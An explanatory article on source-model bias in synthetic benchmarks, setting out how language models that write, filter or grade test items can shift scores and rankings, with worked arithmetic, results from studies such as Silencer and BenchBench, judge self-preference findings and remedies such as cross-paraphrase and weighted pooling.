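# Source-model bias: when a benchmark is written by one of the models it evaluates

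## What source-model bias is and how it enters a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give the tasks to several language models (programs that read and produce text, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini), and readers treat the resulting ranking as a ranking of ability. People used to write nearly all of these tasks, but language models now write many of them, and the writer is often one of the models being ranked.

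Source-model bias, which several papers call self-bias, is the part of a model's score, relative to other models, that arises because that model or a related model wrote the test. The source model, which some papers call the generator or the designer, is the model that wrote the content. A synthetic benchmark is a test whose questions, documents or answer key came wholly or partly from a language model. An evaluated model is one whose score the benchmark reports.

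### Why language models write tests

The most obvious reason to have a model write a benchmark is money. *A2RBench* (2026), a pipeline for abstract reasoning puzzles, puts the price of a hand-made ARC puzzle at $25 to $50 and that of a GSM8K math word problem at $8 to $12. Its own tasks cost 1.6 cents each on average, because the pipeline spends 19 cents to have a model invent and check a rule, then reuses that rule for many puzzles. Pipelines that write each question from scratch cost more. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports $48.67 in model fees for 199 personal finance questions, or about 24 cents each. Any human checking costs extra.

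Old benchmarks also saturate, meaning that the best models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. In *ActuBench* (2026), which tests fifty models on actuarial problems, four tied at 98 percent on the hundred hardest multiple-choice items. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, add that users want tests fitted to their own tasks, and that people struggle to write questions hard enough for models that match or exceed them.

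Some subjects have no test at all. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) note that some languages have so little labelled data that a human-made test may not be feasible. In software engineering, Bouzenia and Pradel (2026), in *BenchMeUp*, had agents (models that work through many steps with tools) build benchmarks for four kinds of task from plain-language descriptions. Of the 196 finished items, 189 ran from start to finish, but whether they measure the right thing still needs checking.

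### The steps of a pipeline

Most pipelines involve choosing topics, writing items and the answer key, filtering the items and grading the answers. A model can do each of these steps.

Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) show the whole sequence in *BenchBench*. They start with a human-written test and extract a "domain card", a summary of its subfields, key terms and constraints. Six models then act as item writers, filling quotas for topic, format and difficulty. Each also supplies a reference answer with every question, which makes it the key writer too. Ten models attempt all the questions, and a separate model acts as the filter, flagging ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers. After filtering, 14,893 of the 16,669 items remain. Software grades the answers it can match exactly or numerically, and a judge, a model that grades other models' outputs, grades the remaining 22 percent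 or so.

One developer's models can hold several of these roles at once. In that pipeline, Gemini 2.5 Flash both wrote and answered questions, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro served as the judge. In *FinInteract* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous financial questions, GPT-5 writes each item, five runs of GPT-5 and five of GPT-5-mini verify it, and GPT-4o-mini grades those runs. All three models come from OpenAI. *ActuBench* uses separate agents to draft questions, write wrong options and verify items, which helps to catch mistakes. But separate agents help against source-model bias only if they use different model families, since two copies of one model with different instructions have the same training.

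### When a test is easier for everybody

Source-model bias is a statistical interaction, meaning that the effect of a test's authorship on a model's score depends on which model is taking the test. A source model may score higher on its own test than on a human-written one only because its own test is easier. If every other model's score rises by the same amount, authorship has not changed the comparison between models.

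Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) illustrate the distinction with data in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*. They started with two human-written reading-comprehension datasets: CondaQA, which tests the implications of negated statements, and DROP, which tests reasoning about quantities in a passage. They gave GPT-4-Turbo Wikipedia passages from these datasets and had it write new questions, along with small edits that change the correct answer. The team revised its instructions to the model over several rounds, and one member checked the output each time. By the end, that member judged 72.8 percent of the new CondaQA questions and 88.7 percent of the new DROP questions valid under the original guidelines. Sixteen language-technology researchers then compared the human and machine versions and often preferred the machine's.

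To compare difficulty, Gill and colleagues kept only valid items, paid people to answer them, and used a question only when at least two of three people agreed on the answer. Because the answer key came from people, GPT-4-Turbo could not gain points from mistakes in a key it had written itself. They then tested five models on both versions. The CondaQA figures below are percentages of correct answers, and the DROP figures measure word overlap with the right answer.

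| Evaluated model | CondaQA: human | CondaQA: GPT-4-Turbo | Change | DROP: human | DROP: GPT-4-Turbo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo (source model) | 76.7 | 79.7 | +3.0 | 59.3 | 81.8 | +22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | +14.3 | 61.7 | 84.8 | +23.1 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | +10.7 | 74.3 | 90.9 | +16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | +0.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 | +24.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | +5.6 | 57.9 | 75.8 | +17.9 |

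Every model did better on the machine-written questions. On DROP, the source model, GPT-4-Turbo, gained 22.5 points, while the other four gained 20.4 on average. On CondaQA, it gained 3.0 points and the others averaged 7.8. Relative to the others, GPT-4-Turbo rose by about 2 points on DROP and fell by about 5 on CondaQA. Each generated set had only about 60 questions, so these shifts amount to one or two questions on DROP and about three on CondaQA. The experiment shows that the machine-written versions were easier, but it is too small to determine whether they favoured GPT-4-Turbo.

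The CondaQA ranking still changed. GPT-4o rose from last to first, and the source model, GPT-4-Turbo, dropped from second to fourth. GPT-4o and o3-mini, which come from the same developer as GPT-4-Turbo, gained much more than Llama and Qwen. This could mean the benchmark favors models from the source model's developer, but the DROP scores show no similar pattern, and the ranking of the five models on DROP did not change.

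### Two authors, two tests

With two source models that take each other's tests, simple arithmetic separates ability from authorship. Suppose models A and B produce these scores:

| | A's test | B's test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 84 | 70 |
| Model B | 76 | 72 |

Each model outscores the other on the test it wrote. Suppose A's true lead in ability is *d* points, and authorship adds *h* points to the author's score, the same for both models. A's lead is then *d* + *h* = 84 − 76 = 8 on its own test and *d* − *h* = 70 − 72 = −2 on B's test. Adding the equations gives a true lead of *d* = 3 points, and subtracting them gives an authorship advantage of *h* = 5 points.

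Test difficulty cancels out of these equations because each one compares two models on the same questions. It does not cancel out of the own-author gap, which is a model's score on items it or its family wrote minus its score on items others wrote. A's own-author gap is 84 − 70 = 14 and B's is 72 − 76 = −4, although authorship gives each model the same 5-point advantage. The gaps differ because A's test is 9 points easier for both models, which adds 9 to A's gap and subtracts 9 from B's. Zheng and colleagues report a family version of this gap, which will be positive for a family that writes easier questions than others do, even if authorship gives it no advantage.

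The solution assumes that authorship helps both models equally. Without that assumption, there are three unknowns (the ability gap and each model's authorship advantage) but only two measured leads, one from each test. The scores determine only the sum of the two advantages, which is 10 points. If A's advantage is 8 and B's is 2, the models are equally able. If A has the entire 10-point advantage, B is the better model by 2 points, and if B has it, A is better by 8. Adding a third author would provide more comparisons for checking the assumption. The arithmetic also assumes that authorship adds the same number of points at any score, which fails near 100, where an author has little room to gain.

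### Four routes from authorship to score

**Familiar topics.** A model asked for 200 history questions may write 40 on the Second World War and none on medieval Mali. It is unlikely to write a good question about a fact it never learned, so its test tends to miss its own gaps but may cover another model's gaps well. Topic mix alone can change scores by several points. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared evaluation sets with different compositions and found that a model's accuracy varied across them by an average of 3.39 points in English and 4.95 in Korean, and that rankings also changed. No source model chose the topics in that experiment, so it shows how sensitive scores are to the mix, but not how far a source model would skew it. A fixed topic list with quotas, like the domain cards in *BenchBench*, limits the source model's choice of topics.

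**Familiar wording.** A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and it writes by picking from the probable ones. Perplexity summarises how surprising a whole text is to a given model. For a text of *N* tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(token *i* | the tokens before it) ),

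which equals one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. Three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have a geometric mean of 1/4 and so a perplexity of 4. A model's own writing tends to have low perplexity for that model, because it consists of tokens the model rated likely.

The same problem can appear as "A 12-litre tank loses 3 litres an hour. When is it empty?" or as "Determine the time to complete depletion of a 12 L reservoir under a constant outflow of 3 L/h." A source model that favours the second style fills its test with it, and models with other habits have to read less familiar phrasing. Yuan and colleagues hypothesize that a model understands familiar phrasing better and so answers more questions correctly, though low perplexity does not by itself produce a right answer. This should probably matter little for a question as short as the tank problem and more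 for long or ambiguous ones.

**The source model's mistakes can enter the answer key.** A model that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year might ask how many days there are from 28 February to 1 March 1900 and enter 2 in the key. When it takes the test, it gets the point for answering 2, while a model that correctly answers 1 loses it. If 10 of the 100 answers in the key are wrong, a flawless model scores 90 and a source model that repeats its own answers scores 100. Yuan and colleagues found that these shared mistakes were the largest of the three contributors they measured, ahead of topics and wording.

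A wrong answer key favours the model that wrote it only to the extent that this model repeats the mistake more often than other models make it. Models share many mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a multiple-choice benchmark, the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Much of the undeserved credit from a wrong key would therefore also go to other models, though not equally. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) links higher agreement on wrong answers to having the same developer, the same base architecture and a similar size. Shared mistakes also limit how well a vote among several models can correct the key. On the Colombian questions, a vote of fifteen models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time.

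**Selection of items.** Many pipelines keep or drop an item based on whether particular models answered it correctly, which shifts scores through a selection effect. Suppose models A and B are equally able, and each solves 60 of 100 questions, 40 of them the same. If a filter keeps only the 60 questions A solved, A scores 100 percent on them and B scores 67. If it instead keeps only the 40 that A failed, A scores 0 and B scores 50. Running the models again on the kept questions would narrow these gaps, because their answers vary between runs, but the first filter would still favor A and the second would still favor B.

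Both kinds of filter are in use. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes a set of physics problems filtered to keep only those GPT-5 could solve, in one attempt for the easier ones and in at least one of three for the hard ones. The paper warns that problems written by Gemini 3 Pro or filtered by GPT-5 probably favour those model families, though its datasets are used for training, not for ranking models. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) instead selected for difficulty, because its pool of 599 candidate tasks proved too easy. The team kept the groups of tasks with the lowest average score across Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Averaging the scores spreads the penalty across the three developers' models, but models from other developers avoid it.

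The penalty can extend to models related to the one used as a filter. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examined filters that keep the items a chosen model gets wrong. When the filtering model and the evaluated model shared a pretrained base, the evaluated model's rank fell in some cases and never improved. Through filtering, a model's role in making a test can lower its score as well as raise it.

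### Contamination and judge self-preference

Contamination occurs when a model's training data contain the test's questions. The model can then recall an answer that it could not have worked out. Only models trained on the leaked text benefit, and *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) simulates this by raising the scores of a random 10 or 30 percent of models. Source-model bias can appear even on new questions that no model has seen in training, so a fresh synthetic benchmark can avoid contamination and still favour the model that wrote it.

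Contamination can also hide the bias. Suppose leaked questions add 6 points to a model's score on a human-written test, and authorship adds 5 points to its score on its own test. If the tests are equally difficult, the model scores 1 point lower on its own test. Yuan and colleagues found that some models looked worse on model-written tests than on human-written ones, and traced the difference to leaked human questions.

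Judge self-preference is a judge's tendency to grade its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. It arises during grading, so it can occur even on a test that people wrote. A multiple-choice test with a fixed answer key has no judge but can still have source-model bias.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 as judges of news summaries. Each model chose between a summary it had written and one it had not. The models favoured their own summaries more than human judgements supported. For example, people preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's in only 57 percent of comparisons, while GPT-4 preferred its own much more strongly. GPT-4 also identified its own summaries with 73.5 percent accuracy, and when training made a model better at recognising its own text, the model also showed stronger self-preference.

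Later work disputes the size of the effect. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reasoned that a judge may vote for its own bad answer because the question is too hard for it to judge. When they replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model, an average of 89.6 percent of the preference disappeared. When they reran the news-summary experiment with this control, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 no longer favoured themselves. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also found no significant self-preference across ten judges once it controlled for quality.

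*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) used a different control and found a clear effect. Eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising US physicians, and each then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. The study compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average and by nearly three for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison relies on the opinions of other models, and the physicians' review of the answers is still incomplete, so a judge that disagrees with the other seven is not necessarily wrong.

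Perplexity may also affect grading. Earlier work cited by Ansari and colleagues found that model judges rate low-perplexity text more highly than people do. A pipeline in which one model both writes the questions and grades the answers can therefore combine two biases in one score. Xu and colleagues separate them by using one setup in which a model writes the test and an independent metric scores the answers, and another in which the model grades answers to a test that people wrote.

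## Mathematics and knowledge questions written by seven models

Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024) made an early measurement of source-model bias in *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*. They wanted to know whether a company with no test data could have a model write some. They used six models, two each from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mixtral lines. Each model wrote its own versions of six human-made datasets from a few real examples, and the researchers then tested all six models on every version. The tasks were sorting user requests by purpose, marking names in a text, and rating how similar two sentences are.

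### The 2024 bias factor

Their measure, the bias factor, involves two subtractions. The first takes the six models' average score on a test away from each model's score, which removes the test's difficulty. The second compares a model's result on its own test with its average result on the other five:

bias factor of K = (K's score on K's test − average score on K's test) − average over the other authors' tests of (K's score − average score)

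In the previous section's example, model A scored 84 on its own test, where the two models averaged 80, and 70 on B's test, where they averaged 71. Its bias factor is 4 − (−1) = 5, and B's is 1 − (−4) = 5. Both equal the 5-point authorship advantage calculated from the two equations.

With only two models, the bias factors are always equal, because each is half of A's advantage plus half of B's. The advantages mix because the average score on a test includes its author's own raised score. With six models, they mix less. If authorship simply adds points, a model's bias factor is five sixths of its own advantage plus one sixth of the other authors' average advantage.

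The results below are on a scale where a perfect score is 1, so 0.03 means three points out of a hundred.

| Source model | Mean bias factor | Lowest of six datasets | Highest of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.033 | −0.020 | +0.113 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.020 | −0.055 | +0.137 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.016 | −0.074 | +0.012 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.035 | −0.102 | +0.009 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | +0.016 | −0.012 | +0.058 |
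| Mixtral 8x7B | +0.062 | +0.004 | +0.223 |

The average over all 36 values is about +0.013, and 14 of the 36 are negative. Only the Mixtral pair fits Maheshwari and colleagues' conclusion that smaller models favour their own data and larger ones do not. In the GPT pair the larger model has the higher factor, as they acknowledge. The average they printed for Llama 3 70B, −0.095, is the sum of its six values. The mean is −0.016, so the smaller Llama has the lower factor. Even the Mixtral result relies largely on one dataset of paired tweets, which supplies 60 percent of the smaller model's total.

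Each dataset had only 200 test examples, so differences of a few hundredths could easily be noise. The lasting contributions were the measure and a recommendation to have several models write the data and average the results.

### Seven models take one another's tests

Yuan and colleagues presented a larger study, *Silencer*, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. Its seven source models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-Plus, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B. Each wrote multiple-choice tests to match two human-written tests, MATH (competition mathematics problems) and MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning across academic subjects). All seven models then took every test.

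The models wrote their questions with BenchMaker, a pipeline that Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*. The model starts from a task description and writes a question, its reasoning, the answer options and the correct answer, checking its work at each step. It then answers its own question several times. If its most common answer differs from the one it first marked as correct, it compares the reasoning for each and picks one.

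BenchMaker also uses those repeated answers to judge difficulty. The more often the model disagrees with its own key, the harder the pipeline rates the question, and it shows the model the hardest ones as examples to outdo. On MMLU-Pro material this rating had a correlation of 0.415 with the questions' real difficulty, while asking the model for a difficulty rating gave only 0.089. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers line up perfectly, and 0 means no relation.)

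Checking the answer key against the model's own answers raises the model's score, because it makes the key match what the model usually answers, right or wrong. Searching for difficult questions lowers the score, because it favours questions that the model answers inconsistently. The size of the bias could therefore depend on the pipeline as well as on the model.

### How the study measures self-bias

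The seven tests differ in difficulty, so raw scores on them are not comparable. Yuan and colleagues divide each score by the average score of a group of *K* reference models on the same test:

relative score of M = *K* × (M's score) / (sum of the *K* reference models' scores)

self-bias of M = M's relative score on its own test − M's relative score on the human-written test

Suppose a model scores 66 on the human test, where the reference average is 60, and 54 on its own test, where the average is 45. Its relative scores are 1.10 and 1.20, so its self-bias is 0.10, even though its raw score is 12 points lower on its own test.

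The seven models had an average self-bias of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 on the MMLU-Pro material, or roughly 6 and 3.5 points on a test with an average score of 60. The individual values vary widely. An asterisk marks models that a statistical check flagged for contamination with the human-written questions.

| Source model | Mathematics | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.092 | 0.12 |
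| Qwen-Plus | 0.058 | 0.11 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B | −0.021* | 0.006* |
| GPT-4o | 0.057 | 0.013* |
| QwQ-32B | 0.008* | −0.006* |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.14 | 0.027* |

Claude 3.5 Haiku accounts for more than half of the mathematics total. Without it, the average falls from 0.103 to 0.056, which is close to the figure for knowledge questions.

The flagged models show almost no self-bias, and two of the values are negative, because leaked questions raise their scores on the human test, which the formula subtracts. Those higher scores also raise the reference average on the human test, so the unflagged models look weaker there and their self-bias looks larger.

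The check predicts each model's score on the human test from scores on model-written tests and flags models that beat the prediction. A flag is not independent proof of a leak, because the check responds to much the same gap that makes self-bias negative, whatever the cause of the gap.

The averages are more reliable than the individual rows because contamination moves self-bias from one model's row to another's without changing the total. In this part of the study, the seven models that wrote the tests are also the reference models, so their relative scores on the human test must average exactly 1, however contaminated some of them are. The average self-bias is therefore the average amount by which models score above the group average on their own tests, which was 10.3 percent in mathematics. A model's gain on its own test also lowers the other six models' relative scores on that test, by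 an average of 0.017 each in mathematics.

Dividing by the average also distorts the individual rows, because scores on an easy test bunch together near the top and all relative scores move towards 1. A model that scores 80 against an average of 50 has a relative score of 1.6. If an easier test raises its score to 95 and the average to 80, its relative score falls to 1.19 without any authorship effect. Strong models then appear to have negative self-bias and weak ones positive. These errors cancel across the whole group if the seven tests are about equally easy.

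### Separating wording, topics and wrong labels

To find out where the bias comes from, Yuan and colleagues built mixed tests in which the model under study supplied only one ingredient. They measured how much higher its relative score was on these tests than on the human test. The last row of the table shows the ordinary case, in which the model supplies every ingredient.

| What the test isolates | Who chose the questions | Who worded them | Who wrote the key | Mathematics | Knowledge |
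|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | People | The model | People | 0.0205 | 0.0061 |
| Topics | The model | o3-mini | o3-mini | 0.0247 | 0.0077 |
| Wrong labels | People | People | The model | 0.0921 | 0.0545 |
| Whole self-bias | The model | The model | The model | 0.1032 | 0.0575 |

Wrong labels have by far the largest effect on both kinds of test. But the three parts add up to more than the total self-bias, with a sum of 0.1373 against 0.1032 in mathematics and 0.0683 against 0.0575 for knowledge. Yuan and colleagues report that wrong labels contribute 67 percent in mathematics and 80 percent for knowledge, which are shares of the larger sums. As shares of the actual self-bias, these figures would be 89 and 95 percent, and the other two parts would add up to more than the remainder, so neither set of percentages divides the bias into separate pieces.

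One likely reason is that the effects overlap. A model that gets a point on its own test by repeating its mistake cannot get another on the same question through familiar wording. Another possible reason is that the wrong-label test uses human-written questions. A model may mislabel a competition problem more often than a question it devised and checked itself, which would make the wrong-label figure too high for tests that models write.

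The topic figures are the least certain. The definition calls for people to reword and answer the model's questions, but that would have taken too much labour, so OpenAI's o3-mini did both. Two of the seven source models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, are also OpenAI models. If o3-mini shares some of their mistakes, an answer key containing those mistakes would raise their scores, and the study would count the increase as a topic effect. The topic and wording effects also differ by only 0.004 in mathematics and 0.002 in knowledge, so their order could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

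Like *Silencer*, *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (2025) found that models can choose questions to their own advantage. In SKATE, models set each other challenges whose answers a program can check. When the analysis kept only the questions that the model writing them had answered correctly, every model's questions favoured it over its competitors. This filter guarantees the author a perfect score, so some of the advantage is a selection effect. The result shows that a model could build a test around its strengths, but not how large the bias is in a test that keeps the questions its author got wrong.

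### Why a model tends to agree with its own key

Yuan and colleagues also give a short proof that self-labelling raises agreement on average. Take one question and *T* models, where model *i* gives answer *y* with probability *p*ᵢ(*y*). If the same model writes the key and later answers the question afresh, the chance that the two match is the sum of *p*ᵢ(*y*)² over all possible answers. If model *j* writes the key, the chance is the sum of *p*ᵢ(*y*)*p*ⱼ(*y*). The proof compares two averages:

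E₁ = (1/*T*) × Σᵢ Σ_y *p*ᵢ(*y*)² (every model marked against its own key)

E₂ = (1/*T*²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y *p*ᵢ(*y*)*p*ⱼ(*y*) (every model marked against every key, including its own)

Subtracting one from the other and collecting terms gives

E₁ − E₂ = (1/2*T*²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y [*p*ᵢ(*y*) − *p*ⱼ(*y*)]²,

which cannot be negative, because it is a sum of squares.

Suppose a question has two possible labels. One model chooses the first label with probability 0.9, and a second model chooses it with probability 0.6. The first model agrees with its own key with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The other entries are calculated the same way.

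| | Key by the first model | Key by the second model |
|---|---|---|
| First model answers | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Second model answers | 0.58 | 0.52 |

Self-labelling gives an average of (0.82 + 0.52)/2 = 0.67, while all four pairings average 0.625. The difference is 0.045, as the formula requires.

The second model nevertheless agrees less often with its own answer key (0.52) than with the first model's (0.58). Its answers vary so much that they often don't match its own key. The theorem is about the average over the group, so an individual model can still agree less with its own key than with another model's.

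The second model still does better relative to the first on its own key, where it trails by 6 points, than on the first model's key, where it trails by 24. From these gaps, the two equations in the previous section give a true lead of 15 points for the first model and an average authorship advantage of 9 points. For any two models, that average advantage is half the sum of the squared differences between their probabilities, so it cannot be negative.

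The proof is about agreement between models and does not involve the correct answer. If two models always answer correctly, or always make the same mistake, their probabilities are identical and self-labelling gains nothing. The advantage comes from answering differently from the other models, and it does harm when the answer that only the author favours is wrong.

### The remedy, step by step

*Silencer* is also the name of a procedure for reducing the bias. Each of its first three steps changes the individual questions to address one of the three causes.

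**Shared attributes.** Before writing questions, each model lists attributes a question might have, such as topic or number of reasoning steps, and possible values for each. Each model then reads all the lists, merges duplicates and drops weak entries. It writes its questions from the combined list, so the topics it tends to choose no longer determine its whole test.

**Cross-paraphrase** picks a source model at random for each question and has it reword the question without changing the meaning, options or answer. The original author can be picked, so with seven models, about one question in seven is reworded by the model that wrote it.

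In label calibration, all the source models answer the reworded question and give their reasons. The model that wrote the question then reads the responses and chooses the final label. This can correct mistakes that the other responses reveal, but it leaves the decision to the model with the conflict of interest. By o3-mini's count, calibration raised the share of correct labels in mathematics from 87.7 to 89.2 percent. The share rose from 83.3 to 88.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku but fell from 90.0 to 89.1 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

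Self-bias does not depend only on the number of wrong labels. Qwen-Plus had the least accurate answer key before calibration, at 81.9 percent, yet its self-bias in mathematics was 0.058, compared with 0.39 for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The last step, **weighted pooling**, combines the models' tests into one. A test with less self-bias should supply more of the questions, but the users of such a procedure usually have no human-written test with which to measure the bias. Yuan and colleagues use the pooled test as a substitute:

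1. Give every author's test the same weight.
2. Calculate each model's weighted average relative score over all the tests.
3. For each test, calculate the correlation between the models' scores on it and their weighted averages.
4. Make each test's new weight proportional to that correlation, counting negative correlations as zero and adding a tiny constant.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the weights stop changing, then draw questions at random from each test in proportion to its weight.

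If three tests have correlations of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.55 with the pool, they supply about 40, 37 and 23 percent of the questions. Yuan and colleagues also tried weighting the tests by each author model's accuracy or estimated self-bias. The correlation between the inverse of the weights and the self-bias they had measured against human tests was 0.86 for the method above, 0.53 for estimated self-bias and 0.34 for accuracy.

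The method relies on the pooled test being less biased than the individual tests, which may not be true when few models write them. In the earlier example, model A leads model B 84 to 76 on its own test and trails 70 to 72 on B's. With equal weights, A has an overall lead of 3 points, which is its true lead. A's test produces the same ranking and B's reverses it, so the next round gives A's test nearly all the weight, and A's lead in the pool is inflated to 8 points.

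If the same loop had started with most of the weight on B's test, it would have settled there instead. This contradicts a proof in the study's appendix that the loop reaches the same weights from any starting point. The experiments always used at least three authors, but the weights were still poor with three. The correlation between the inverse of the weights and measured self-bias was only 0.45 with three authors, rising to 0.95 with seven. Authors that share a bias could cause a similar failure in a larger pool, because their tests would together outweigh a sounder test that gives different results.

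### Which steps reduce the bias

To test each step, Yuan and colleagues drew between three and seven of the question-writing models at random, repeated the draw 1,000 times and averaged the results. They added nine further models to the reference group and a third human-written test, HellaSwag, in which models choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday description. The larger reference group probably explains why the starting values differ a little from those above. The table shows the average self-bias that remained.

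| Procedure | Mathematics | Knowledge | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchMaker alone | 0.1205 | 0.0802 | 0.1102 |
| With shared attributes | 0.1179 | 0.0748 | 0.1059 |
| With cross-paraphrase | 0.1074 | 0.0759 | 0.1107 |
| With label calibration | 0.1109 | 0.0583 | 0.1021 |
| With all three | 0.1002 | 0.0517 | 0.0934 |
| All three, plus equal pooling | 0.0218 | 0.0076 | 0.0178 |
| All three, plus weighted pooling | 0.0140 | 0.0011 | 0.0053 |

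In mathematics, the three item-level steps together remove 0.0203 of the bias. Pooling with equal weights removes another 0.0784, about three quarters of the total improvement, and adjusting the weights removes 0.0078 more. The share from equal-weight pooling is similar for common sense and a little over half for knowledge questions, where label calibration helps more.

Most of this drop comes from dilution. When five models contribute equally to a pool, each wrote only a fifth of the questions it answers, so only a fifth of its advantage remains. Averaged over pools of three to seven authors, dilution alone would reduce the mathematics figure from 0.1002 to 0.0219, and the study measured 0.0218. The experiment did not test a pool of unmodified questions, but the same calculation suggests that such a pool would leave about 0.026.

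Label calibration lowers self-bias in mathematics by only 0.01, which is surprisingly little given that wrong labels were the largest cause of the bias. This is partly because calibration improved the answer key's accuracy only modestly, leaving most of the wrong labels in place.

Pooling also brought the results closer to those from the human-written tests. In mathematics, the correlation between the reference models' scores on the generated test and on MATH was 0.786 for BenchMaker alone, 0.837 after the item-level steps, 0.922 with equal pooling and 0.939 with adjusted weights. Some of the models had probably seen MATH in training, so scores on even a perfect new test would not match their MATH scores exactly.

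Raising the number of questions per subtopic from 50 to 200 left self-bias at 0.021 under equal pooling, because extra questions reduce random error but not a systematic advantage. With adjusted weights, the same increase lowered self-bias slightly, from 0.014 to 0.011. The whole procedure uses about 30 percent more tokens than writing the questions alone.

The bias does not seem to be limited to BenchMaker. With AttrPrompt, a simpler pipeline that guides the model only with lists of attributes, the initial self-bias was 0.143 for mathematics, 0.115 for knowledge and 0.109 for common sense. The full remedy reduced all three below 0.02.

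### Models that wrote none of the questions

When several models write a benchmark together, each has an advantage only on its own questions, and a model that wrote none is at a small disadvantage. Suppose a model scores 5 points higher on questions it wrote than it would if another model had written them. If seven models write equal shares, a model outside the pool is 5/7, or about 0.7 points, behind each of them overall. With three authors, it is about 1.7 points behind. The authors can still be compared fairly with one another if their advantages are equal.

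The *Silencer* figures allow a rough estimate of the gap that self-bias creates between models that wrote questions and models that didn't, because nine of the sixteen reference models wrote none. With seven question writers and adjusted weights, the writers' remaining self-bias averaged 0.005. Relative scores average 1 over the whole reference group, so if that group includes all sixteen models, the other nine must lose about 0.004 on average. The total gap is then 0.009, or about half a point on a test with an average score of 60. With three question writers, the remaining self-bias was 0.030, and the same calculation gives a gap of just over 2 points.

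This estimate could be too low. The human test no longer cancels out when the authors and the reference models are different groups, so if the authors had seen more of MATH in training than the outsiders had, their self-bias would look smaller than it was. One of the nine outsiders could also have lost more than the average. Several of the nine, including Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3, come from the same developers as the authors and might share some of their advantage, so a model from an unrelated developer could do worse than the average outsider.

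Another approach is to have several models write the questions but never score a model on its own. In *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), each of 19 models wrote 30 mathematics problems and attempted those written by the others. Every model therefore takes a slightly different test, and the model that wrote the hardest problems doesn't have to solve them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's problems had the lowest solution rate, 62.9 percent, so leaving them out would inflate its raw score.

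*MathDuels* corrects for this with a Rasch model, a standard method from educational testing. It estimates an ability *s* for each solver and a difficulty *d* for each problem, so that

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s* − *d*))).

A solver whose ability equals the problem's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is 1 higher succeeds 73 percent of the time. Because the formula accounts for difficulty, it can place models that faced different problems on one scale. An outside model can therefore take every problem without giving the models that wrote the problems an advantage over it.

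Some links between author and solver remain in that design. GPT-5.4 enters twice, with high and low reasoning effort, and each version can attempt problems that the other wrote. GPT-5.4 also decides which answer is right when solvers disagree with a key, but when Gemini 3.1 Pro did that job instead, it chose the same answer on 99.4 percent of the problems that both accepted. The headline *MathDuels* rating gives half its weight to how hard a model's own problems are, so the separate solver rating is a better measure of problem-solving.

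### Whether the results hold for newer models

The seven source models in *Silencer* date from 2024 and early 2025, so they are several generations old as of December 2026. No study appears to have repeated the experiment with current models. *Deconstructing Self-Bias in LLM-generated Translation Benchmarks* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest confirmation, having found self-bias in translation.

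Bias due to wrong labels is the part most likely to have shrunk. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) had eight models each try to write 44 questions that would survive criticism, first their own and then that of other models. 79.5 percent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's questions passed its own check but failed the others', compared with 15.9 percent for GPT-4o, which also wrote questions for *Silencer*, and zero for GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and two other recent models. In *MathDuels*, the verifier rejected only 11 of 570 problems as invalid.

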